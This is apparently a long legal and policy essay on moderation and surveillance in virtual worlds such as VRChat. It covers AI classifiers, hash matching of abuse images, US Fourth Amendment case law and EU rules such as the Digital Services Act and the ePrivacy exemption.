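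Roblox works on a larger scale. In July 2025 it said its users sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages and talked for 1.1 million hours a day. One of its systems, Sentinel, looks for adults grooming children. It takes one-minute snapshots of chat and compares them with two collections of messages, one harmless and one from past cases of abuse. A single message is rarely enough to flag a user, so the system keeps a running score of which collection the user's conversations resemble more. Human analysts investigate users whose scores move towards the abusive collection. Roblox said that Sentinel led to about 1,200 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse cases in the first half of 2025.

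Language models have changed the classification step. Older classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule means new training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy along with the message and explain their verdict. An operator could ban strike recruitment in the plaza that afternoon by adding a paragraph. (Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whose choice an AI moderator expresses apply most clearly to software of this kind.)

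### How often the software is wrong

Companies publish far more about how much they remove than about how often they are wrong. In an unusually frank statement in January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It then relaxed both its rules and its automated enforcement, and said that mistakes in the United States had roughly halved by the first quarter of 2025. Meta produced these figures itself, and they cover posts on its platforms as a whole.

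Live speech is harder to moderate. Roblox has published a classifier that detects abuse in voice chat. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless clips, its 2025 version catches roughly six in ten abusive ones. In a day, 1.1 million hours of talk contains 264 million 15-second clips. If nearly all are harmless, a system with that error rate would wrongly flag about 2.6 million of them. Playing each of those once would take some 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts. An operator can raise the threshold and miss more abuse, use a better model to recheck flagged clips, or let the software punish people without a human check.

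Reports to the police also contain many false leads. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports from the American clearing house in 2024 and found that 48% of them described nothing criminal under German law. That figure shows how many innocent people's messages can end up with the police, but it isn't the software's error rate, because the reports follow American definitions and some come from users or staff.

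Redeker and colleagues think that adequate automated moderation for virtual worlds is "not in sight", because the software misses context. They draw partly on interviews published in 2023, and language models now follow conversations much better than the systems in use then. The objection is still a good one for gestures, distance and gaze, where a model has to judge whether an avatar is dancing or groping somebody.

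### Why live conduct takes more watching

A moderator can read a notice on a virtual plaza's wall after someone complains about it, but can review a spoken remark only if someone was already recording. ITIF's *Content Moderation in Multi-User Immersive Experiences*, a 2022 report by a technology policy think tank, identifies this as a basic difference between immersive spaces and ordinary social media, because much of the activity in immersive spaces happens in real time and leaves no lasting record.

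Operators can check a picture before anyone sees it, but they can't check live speech in advance, so they have to listen as it happens to limit the harm. Redeker and colleagues compare human moderators in virtual worlds to police on patrol because the moderators roam busy areas, make themselves visible and calm arguments down. Moderators can also teleport to trouble spots and throw people out.

Moderators need context to judge a complaint, which widens the recording further. An avatar that reaches out a hand may be waving, playing a game or harassing someone, and a moderator needs both avatars' positions and the minute beforehand to tell which. A recording made for a complaint about one man can therefore also capture two friends whispering behind him.

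Rolling recording on the headset is the least intrusive of these designs because most of the recording is erased without anyone hearing it. But it depends on someone filing a report, and if most players never do, the operator misses most of the abuse. An operator that takes harassment seriously therefore has a good reason to scan everything, as Activision does.

Some operators apply looser rules in private spaces. In the virtual world VRChat, the guidelines permit "inflammatory behavior" in private instances if everyone there agrees and neither the world's rules nor the instance's owner forbids it. This doesn't prove that VRChat listens less in private instances, but it has less reason to listen where it has fewer rules to enforce.

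### When the operator works for the police

The Fourth Amendment covers a private company's search only if the company acts as an instrument or agent of the government. Many federal appeals courts decide this by asking whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company searched to help the police or for its own purposes.

A private search can count as a government search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but didn't require railways to test some workers for alcohol and drugs. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

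Courts usually find that operators have their own motives for moderating content. In *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) accepted that Google has a strong business interest in keeping child abuse images off its services, since users would leave a service known for them. In February the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Google had violated a user's Fourth Amendment rights by flagging abuse images in his photo library (The Law Reporters, *Wisconsin Supreme Court*, 2026).

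An operator that uses software to score speech for threats so that people keep visiting its plaza is acting privately, even if the police sometimes benefit. If a detective asks the operator to add "picket" and "walkout" to the terms it looks for, and the operator does so as a favour, it has probably become the state's agent. Cases between these two are harder because an operator can nearly always point to some commercial reason for a scan, and a court that accepts any such reason will hardly ever find that the operator acted for the state. If the police describe "emerging risks" at a monthly meeting and the operator adjusts its software afterwards, the people in the plaza would have trouble proving what it would have done without the meeting.

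### A duty to report without a duty to look

Under a US federal statute, companies don't have to monitor users or search for child sexual abuse material. But if a provider knows of apparent abuse material on its service, it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse that received Roblox's reports. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to the grooming and trafficking of children and raised the fines, which can reach $1 million for a large provider that repeatedly fails to report.

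If Congress required the scans, they would resemble the railway tests but with even more government involvement, and defendants would argue that every scan was a warrantless government search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument that the existing reporting duty made Google a government agent, because the statute requires reports, not searches.

The duty to report gives companies a reason not to scan, since each thing they find creates a legal obligation and they have little to report if they don't look. Apple, which had dropped a plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, filed 267 reports in 2023, while Google filed about 1.47 million.

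In *Lowers*, Thacker interpreted "apparent" to include images that may or may not turn out to be abuse. The law firm commentary *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (ZwillGen, 2026) supports this reading because it should help stop a recent effort to narrow what providers may report. Users' doubtful images therefore reach the clearing house too.

Unlike the companies, the clearing house, NCMEC, has been treated as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that it is a governmental entity or at least acts as the government's agent. AOL's filter had stopped an email after matching one of its four attached images to a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and all four attachments. Gorsuch held that the analyst's search went beyond AOL's because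 the message and the other three attachments could have contained anything.

### Files that no employee has opened

The private search doctrine comes mainly from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). It lets the government repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but not go further. In *Jacobsen*, employees of a freight company opened a damaged package and found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder. They put the bags back and called a federal drug agent, who took them out again. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant because looking inside told him nothing beyond what the employees had already learned and told him.

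Google often reports suspected child abuse images that none of its employees have looked at. When a trained reviewer decides that an image shows child abuse, software converts the file into a short string of characters, called a hash, which Google stores. Google then compares the hash of each newly uploaded file with the stored ones and may report the new file if two match.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a police officer may then open that file without a warrant. Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) lists the question as a circuit split, and the two 2026 rulings reached opposite conclusions.

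| Case | Appeals court | Could officials open the files without a warrant? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (2016) | Tenth Circuit | No, at least not the unmatched ones | Yes, in a later ruling, because officials had acted in good faith |
| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | Yes | Yes |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | Yes | Yes |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | No | No |
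| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | No | Yes, because police had acted in good faith |
| *Lowers* (2026) | Fourth Circuit | No | Yes, because the link to the search was too remote |
| *Brillhart* (2026) | Eleventh Circuit | Yes | Yes |

In *Miller*, a Kentucky detective opened two email attachments that Google had matched. The judges thought a match made it virtually certain what he would see, so he was only confirming what Google knew. They accepted that the matching was highly reliable because the defendant hadn't challenged that finding.

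*Wilson* had nearly the same facts. Google's report classified four images under a code for the type of abuse, and an agent opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent learned something new and important, what the pictures showed, and used it to get a warrant. It also noted that Google's staff had seen other people's copies of the images but never Luke Wilson's. A California appeals court had already upheld the use of the same four images in Wilson's state prosecution, where he received 45 years to life. The Second Circuit's reasoning in *Maher* was much like the Ninth's.

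In *Lowers*, somebody opened a Google account in September 2019, uploaded 156 files and never used it again, all within half an hour. Google's system matched every file. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them, and NCMEC opened the same 31. Months later, a detective in Virginia opened at least three of the others without a warrant. Judge Thacker held that the detective had violated the Fourth Amendment, and noted that the court record contained no evidence of how accurate Google's matching was. According to a Google manager's affidavit, the system finds images that are "exact or very similar", so a match need not be identical. Judge King agreed with the result but thought the private search doctrine should have applied.

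Four months later, in *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) relied on testimony that any change to a picture changes its hash, so two files with the same hash are identical. A Google employee had once looked at the image, and the officer knew this when she opened Richard Brillhart's copy. The Eleventh Circuit therefore treated the match as a valid private search. The two courts thus disagree partly about the facts, since police learn less from a match when the tool also catches "very similar" images than when it matches only identical files.

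The case for requiring a warrant is stronger than the case against it, mostly because a warrant would be so easy to get. An officer with a hash match and an account name could describe the match to a judge, who would almost certainly issue a warrant. The opposing argument is that a judge's approval adds little when everyone already knows what the file contains, as everyone did in *Miller*. But that knowledge depends on the matching being as reliable as the company believes, and the company's own assurance is a weak reason to skip the judge's review.

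The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. In June 2026 Wisconsin urged it to turn down an appeal about a matched Snapchat video that police had opened, arguing in part that the issue wouldn't affect the prosecution (Mealey's, 2026, *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute*). The same seems true of many cases in the table, since courts often find another reason to admit the evidence.

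### Software that judges something new

Matching relies on a human judgement, because someone once looked at the original. When Sentinel scores a conversation, or a classifier flags a previously unknown photograph, no person has reviewed the content. Even the reasoning in *Brillhart* doesn't obviously extend to these cases. The officer there could be nearly certain what the file contained because an employee had seen the same picture, whereas a classifier's score estimates whether the content resembles past abuse. A Florida court could follow *Brillhart* and still require a warrant before police open content that only a model has flagged.

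Suppose the two friends have moved to a private instance, and the operator's language model transcribes their conversation, flags them as planning to damage the warehouse, and sends the police a summary and the full recording. The police may read the summary, because the operator chose to give it to them. The government would want to argue that an officer who plays the recording only repeats a private search, because the model has already processed all of it. If courts accepted that, very little online would stay protected, because a company's computers process every message they carry. The better view seems to be that the doctrine concerns what people at the company have learned. The summary gives the police grounds to ask for a warrant, which they should get before playing the recording.

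If a human moderator listens to a 30-second clip first, the police may hear the same 30 seconds. It is less clear whether they may hear the rest. In a case Newsom cites, the Eleventh Circuit allowed agents to search all 13 boxes on a shrink-wrapped pallet after a private party had opened one, because it treated the pallet as a single package. A prosecutor could argue that an evening's recording is also a single package. *Ackerman* supports the opposite answer, since a match on one image didn't permit a search of the rest of the email.

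Users have good reasons to want a person to check what the software flags before anyone calls the police. But in the United States that check may remove the need for a warrant, so an operator that does it can leave its users with less protection from the police than one that doesn't.

This matters only where people have a reasonable expectation of privacy, so it could decide the outcome for the friends in the private instance but not for the woman on the bench. Even the friends' expectation of privacy isn't certain. In *Brillhart*, decided ten days after *Chatrie*, the judges called it a close question whether the defendant had any expectation of privacy in his illicit files, and avoided answering it.

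### Europe's ban on general monitoring duties

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids EU governments from requiring online services to monitor everything they carry or actively look for signs of illegal activity. American companies avoid such a duty partly because it might lead courts to exclude the evidence they find. The EU ban protects users' privacy and free expression, and operators' freedom to run their businesses.

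The rule is older than the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide how much scanning is "general". In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), a Belgian music rights society wanted a social network to filter everything its users stored. The Court refused because the network would have had to monitor nearly all of its users' data. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post and others like it. The Court held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts that are identical or equivalent in meaning, as long as the platform doesn't have to assess for itself whether they are illegal.

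In the American cases, roughly, searching for copies of something a court or reviewer has already judged is acceptable, while judging new material draws more suspicion. A government could probably order a platform's operator to block one defamatory recording about a warehouse owner, but it couldn't order the operator to run a model to detect defamation in general.

Article 8 doesn't stop an operator from scanning voluntarily, and under Article 7 a service doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. The Act regulates voluntary scanning mostly by requiring disclosure. All but the smallest companies must publish moderation reports that include indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. When an operator gives its reasons for removing a post, it must state whether software made the decision. The user can also take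 the dispute to an independent body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

Article 18 also requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The man's threat against the speaker would be covered if he had written it on the plaza wall. If he only spoke it, the operator could argue that it was relaying his voice, not hosting it.

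### Private messages need an exemption

For private conversations, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 matters more than the Digital Services Act. It forbids anyone but the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring their communications without consent, unless a law allows it. Since December 2020 it has covered internet messaging and calling services as well as traditional telephone services.

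The EU's telecoms code defines messaging services as those that let a finite number of people communicate, with the participants deciding who receives the message. In an open plaza, nobody picks the listeners, so the operator's software there probably falls under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. In an instance where the host approves each visitor, the participants have chosen their audience, and the operator looks much more like a messaging service. The operator has one good counterargument, which is that the code excludes chat that is only a minor feature of another service and gives online games as a possible example. That exclusion would suit a shooting game better than a virtual world where people go mainly to talk.

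If the directive applies, an operator needs the consent of the users concerned to scan private conversations for harassment. Mentioning moderation in its terms is not enough. The EU has made one exception, a temporary one for detecting child sexual abuse.

Regulation 2021/1232 allowed messaging providers to scan voluntarily for abuse material and grooming, and after one extension it was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March the Parliament voted down a further extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*), and the regulation lapsed. EU institutions revived it in July as Regulation 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* on the German site netzpolitik.org, attributes the revival to a procedural trick.

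The new exemption, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes all audio and any communication with end-to-end encryption, which only the people in the conversation can read. An operator may therefore check a picture that one friend sends the other in private text chat, but it can't use the exemption to listen to them talk.

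Several of its conditions are about accuracy:

- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to deduce the substance of the conversation.
- A person must confirm a suspected case of grooming, or an image nobody has identified before, before the provider reports it.
- Providers must publish their error rates, with the first reports due in early 2027.
- They must delete the data when they no longer need it, and within 12 months at the latest.

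The condition on text is hard for language models to meet. A model that can explain why a chat looks like grooming can identify what the chat is about. An operator could restrict the model to producing a score, but that may not be enough because the condition concerns what the technology is able to do.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that online child sexual abuse is growing. It cites a twelvefold rise in reports of grooming over three years, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Some of that rise may come from the 2024 American law that made reporting grooming compulsory, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of crimes.

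### The permanent law

The exemption is meant to apply until the EU agrees on a permanent regulation, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The original proposal would have let authorities order services to scan encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports that negotiators have provisionally dropped that part.

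Rudl reports that the negotiators largely agree that a new EU centre should be allowed to search publicly accessible places, such as social media and open cloud folders, for known and new abuse material on its own initiative. So the centre could probably search the pictures on the plaza's walls without suspecting anyone.

The talks keep failing over private messages. At least nine member states want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament's negotiators want searches to cover only known material and to target particular users, with a judge's approval. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. The Council worries that the Parliament's limits would reduce the number of cases providers find.

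One compromise would have allowed searches of "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, of individual users. In a virtual world, an operator could call all of its private instances one part of the service. Scanning would then reach everyone in a private instance, and the word "specific" would hardly limit it.

By late November the Council's Irish presidency was considering bypassing the negotiators and going directly to the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable published by Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The presidency reportedly denied contacting the leaders. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the two sides agreed without delay (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners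 call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

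## One virtual world under every test

VRChat is a free platform where people meet as avatars, using a headset, a computer or a phone. Users build its spaces, called worlds, and whoever opens an instance of a world decides who can enter. The same software can host an open plaza, a chat between friends and a staff meeting, so it is a good test case for all the rules. On the morning of 25 November 2026, Japanese time, about 39,500 people were logged in through the games store Steam alone, according to 2game.info's *VRChatの公開インスタンスで、立てた人が部屋を閉じられるように* (2026).

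### How people get in

VRChat's official documentation, in VRChat Wiki's *Instances*, lists eight types of instance. VRChat counts only two of them as public: Public and Group Public, which appear in an open list and admit anyone. It calls the other six private, though some are easy to enter:

- Friends admits the host's friends. Friends+ also admits their friends, the friends of those friends, and so on.
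- Invite makes visitors ask the host first. Invite+ lets friends of the guests ask too.
- Group admits members of a group, or only members with a chosen role. Group+ adds their friends, friends of friends, and so on.

According to the VRChat Wiki, new users start in a home world, which opens as an Invite instance unless they change the setting, so they begin in a private space and have to choose to leave it. An instance normally holds up to about 80 people, and VRChat's staff would have to raise the limit to fit the 200 avatars in our plaza.

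Until recently, only a world's author could moderate its Public instances. An update on 25 November also gave that power to whoever opens the instance. That person can close the instance too, but only while they are in it, 2game.info reported.

In VRChat's *Developer Update* (2023), staff wrote that the company discarded voice audio after relaying it and did not store movement or eye data. They were considering software to detect hateful speech, but only in the two public types of instance. In private instances, a safety team member might record people to investigate a rule breach or because the law required it, though staff expected this to be rare. These plans may have changed. In a reply to VRChat's *Developer Update* (2026), a user asked for news of an "anti-toxicity system" that VRChat had mentioned in June.

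### A city hall without a building

No city runs VRChat, so the example of a public owner here is Metaverse Seoul, which the Seoul Metropolitan Government launched on 16 January 2023 as a free app for phones and computers. The city described it as the first public-sector platform of its kind in the world. Residents could learn about taxes and real estate through their avatars. According to The Korea Times (2023), the virtual mayor's office was open around the clock to anyone who wanted to submit a proposal or say hello, and people could hold meetings there by chat, voice or video during office hours.

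The virtual world lasted less than two years. Bizhankook's *Not a single one survived* gave its closing date as 16 October 2024 and said similar projects by other Korean local governments had almost no users. Wi Jong-hyun, a business professor interviewed for the article, thought public institutions could never have succeeded at this kind of business.

A city can build a world more cheaply on somebody else's platform. Guidoor's *Metaverse Yokosuka* (2024) describes how the Japanese city of Yokosuka promotes itself to tourists with virtual versions of a local shopping street and an island, which visitors enter through VRChat. Yokosuka controls what it built, while VRChat controls the servers and the accounts.

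### The outcomes

The table covers five settings: a Public instance, a Friends+ instance, an Invite instance, a staff meeting in a Group instance that admits only employees, and a hall like Seoul's that a city runs on its own servers. The EU column assumes everybody is in the EU, and the US column assumes everybody is in the United States. VRChat lets hosts choose between servers in San José, Washington, Amsterdam and Tokyo, but the users' location generally matters more than the server's.

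"Settled" means a law's text or a leading ruling already gives the answer, even if no court has applied it to a virtual world. "Guidance" means the answer depends on the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. "Inference" is a prediction from the nearest rule. The GDPR and the Illinois biometric law can apply in many rows, so the table names them only where they decide the result.

| Act | Setting | EU | US |
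|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's AI transcribes speech | Public | Settled: needs notice and a lawful basis (GDPR) | Settled: no constitutional limit (state action). Inference: consent through the terms satisfies wiretap law |
| | Friends+ | Inference: needs consent if this counts as a private conversation (ePrivacy Directive) | Same as Public |
| | Invite | Inference: needs the users' consent (ePrivacy Directive) | Same as Public |
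| | Staff meeting | Inference: needs consent (ePrivacy Directive). Guidance: may not infer emotions from voices (AI Act) | Same as Public, with no federal ban on emotion software |
| | City hall | Settled: the city needs a legal basis other than its own interests (GDPR) | Inference: lawful in open areas, although the Fourth Amendment binds the city (*Katz*) |
| Police identify people live by voice or movement | Public | Settled: outside the AI Act's ban. Inference: routine scanning fails the strict necessity rule (police data directive) | Inference: no warrant to match one speaker's voice (*Macon*), but a warrant for movement data (*Chatrie*) |
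| | Friends+ | Same as Public, but tapping the audio also needs legal authority (national interception law) | Inference: no warrant for what an officer hears after somebody accepts him as a friend (*Carrasquillo*) |
| | Invite | Same as Friends+ | Settled: a warrant to tap the audio, unless a guest agrees (*Katz*) |
| | Staff meeting | Same as Friends+ | Settled: a warrant to tap the audio, unless someone in the meeting, such as the employer, agrees (*Katz*) |
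| | City hall | Settled: outside the AI Act's ban, whoever owns the hall | Inference: same as Public |
| Outside firm records and profiles avatars | Public | Settled: needs a lawful basis even for open speech (GDPR) | Inference: may read the text chat (Stored Communications Act) until VRChat bans it (hacking law) |
| | Friends+ | Same as Public | Inference: same as Public once somebody there accepts it as a friend |
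| | Invite | Same as Public | Settled: may not read stored messages without permission (Stored Communications Act), but a guest may pass them on |
| | Staff meeting | Guidance: may not infer emotions from voices, even if the employer hires it (AI Act) | Inference: lawful under federal law if the employer lets it in (wiretap law) |
| | City hall | Same as Public | Inference: same as Public, and public records law might give it the city's own recordings |

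Several "settled" entries still leave questions open. For instance, the GDPR clearly applies to an operator that transcribes speech in a plaza, but a regulator would still have to decide whether stopping harassment justifies transcribing everyone.

### The staff meeting

Suppose a company holds its weekly meeting in a Group instance and runs software that scores each voice for frustration. EU law forbids this. If the same people were visiting the open plaza in their free time, the operator could run the same software on them, as long as it told them and met the GDPR's conditions. The meeting is protected because the people are at work, not because the room is closed, so a staff meeting in the middle of the plaza would have the same protection.

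The company could get much of the same information by giving a transcript of the meeting to a language model and asking who seemed unhappy. The ban wouldn't apply, because words aren't biometric data. Data protection law would apply, and so would the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on the Romanian employer who read an employee's messages, but both leave the employer room to argue.

The operator could also break the ban without knowing it. None of VRChat's eight instance types is specific to employers, so a tool that estimated anger from voices across the platform would also run in staff meetings held there. The operator would probably invoke the safety exception, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly, as protecting life and health, so it would cover few of the arguments that a moderation tool picks up.

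### The Invite instance in the United States

Under American federal law, moving to a private instance gives users almost no extra protection from the operator. If the two friends from the edge of the plaza moved to an Invite instance, a police officer would then need a warrant to tap their conversation, but the operator could transcribe every word on the same terms as before. In the EU, the operator would probably need their consent.

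The operator's own policy is therefore the friends' main protection from the operator. VRChat's 2023 statement gave private instances a good deal of protection, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published privacy promises, but a company can change its policy. VRChat already collects the relevant data. Its *U.S. State Data Privacy Laws Disclosure* (2024) lists voice, head movement and eye movement, though VRChat doesn't need to keep data it collects to animate an avatar.

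Operators of other virtual worlds handle voice data differently. Under a December 2025 version of Rec Room's *Privacy Policy*, anyone who switched on a microphone consented to monitoring. The company typically kept voice clips for at most a day, but kept suspicious clips and their transcripts longer. In Horizon Worlds, Meta captions a user's speech if someone nearby has captions switched on, then deletes the audio. It keeps recordings attached to user reports for up to two years and uses them to train its models.

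A flat ban on transcription would be a poor answer because a deaf visitor needs the software to caption the speech of people nearby, possibly including two friends who would rather it didn't. The friends lose very little if the text disappears with the caption and much more if the operator stores it, so a rule on keeping transcripts would suit everyone in the room better than a rule on making them.

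### The city hall

By ordinary standards, the virtual city hall is the most public place in the table. A government owns it, entry is free and the mayor invites everyone in. If an EU city built one, police could use live voice identification on its visitors without breaching the AI Act's ban, although the ban would protect the same residents in the lobby of the real city hall.

People with something awkward to ask lose the most from this. Metaverse Seoul had a centre where struggling companies could get advice on management, legal problems and staff. A business owner asking about insolvency there would not want the police to know about his visit, and he might assume that a city's own building was safe. If he ever found out that the police knew, he would have to rely on the strict necessity rule and the right to private life.

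A defender of the Act could reply that hardly anyone is affected, since cities keep closing these places. That was a fair answer for Seoul, but it is less convincing for a city that puts its services on a platform people already use, because residents would keep using the platform for other reasons.

### Changing one fact at a time

Start again with the woman on the bench, in a Public instance on VRChat, wearing a headset and talking about the strike.

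Changing the owner mostly affects her right to speak. VRChat's terms let it suspend her account "for any reason or no reason", as Redeker and colleagues found. Suppose an American city built the plaza as its own world on VRChat, like Yokosuka's. A world's author can warn, mute or kick people in all of that world's Public instances and in most private types. An official who used that power to silence her for criticising the mayor would probably be acting for the state, and she would have a First Amendment claim that she doesn't have against VRChat.

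A change of owner would affect the surveillance rules much less. In Europe, the AI Act's ban would still not apply. In the United States, a city that ran its own servers could not claim to be a private party, so a court would test its scans under the Fourth Amendment from the start. A user scanned in the open plaza would probably lose a Fourth Amendment challenge too.

Changing the entry rule most affects the police in the United States and the operator in the EU. If she moves her talk to an Invite instance, American police need a warrant or a willing guest, and a European operator probably needs consent. In a Friends+ instance, the answers are much less certain. VRChat calls it private, but a stranger can get in if one person inside has carelessly accepted them as a friend, and nobody chose the whole audience. A court that followed the Massachusetts ruling on the Snapchat account would ask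 how carefully people had accepted their friends, and she can't control that for anyone else.

A VRChat host can open an Invite instance to friends without changing its entry rule, because friends can join without asking whenever the host's status is "Join Me". The host may have set that status days earlier and forgotten it. Under the GDPR, this shouldn't count as choosing to address the public, because it still admits only friends. An American prosecutor could cite the status as evidence that the host made little effort to keep people out.

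If the woman uses a laptop instead of a headset, nobody can identify her by the way she moves her body, but software can still recognise her voice. Most of the rules apply as before. She would lose little legal protection in Illinois, because the state's biometric law probably never covered her movements. Under the AI Act, the headset might matter only if she wore it in a virtual reality arcade.

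Changing who is watching can reverse the result even when everything else stays the same. GNET's *Virtual Rallies, Real Belonging?* (2026) describes a real case to test this on. The Southern State Knights, a group affiliated with the Ku Klux Klan, organised several gatherings on VRChat in the summer of 2026. The group explicitly targets young white Christian nationalists, so both the police and VRChat, which prohibits support for violent extremism, have reason to be interested.

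Suppose the group meets in an Invite instance in the United States. If an officer gets in under an invented name because the host carelessly accepted him, he can probably use what he hears. If a member of VRChat's safety team records the meeting to enforce the company's rules, listens to the recording and sends it to the police, the police may play what the employee has already heard. If the police had asked VRChat to make the recording, they would probably have needed a warrant.
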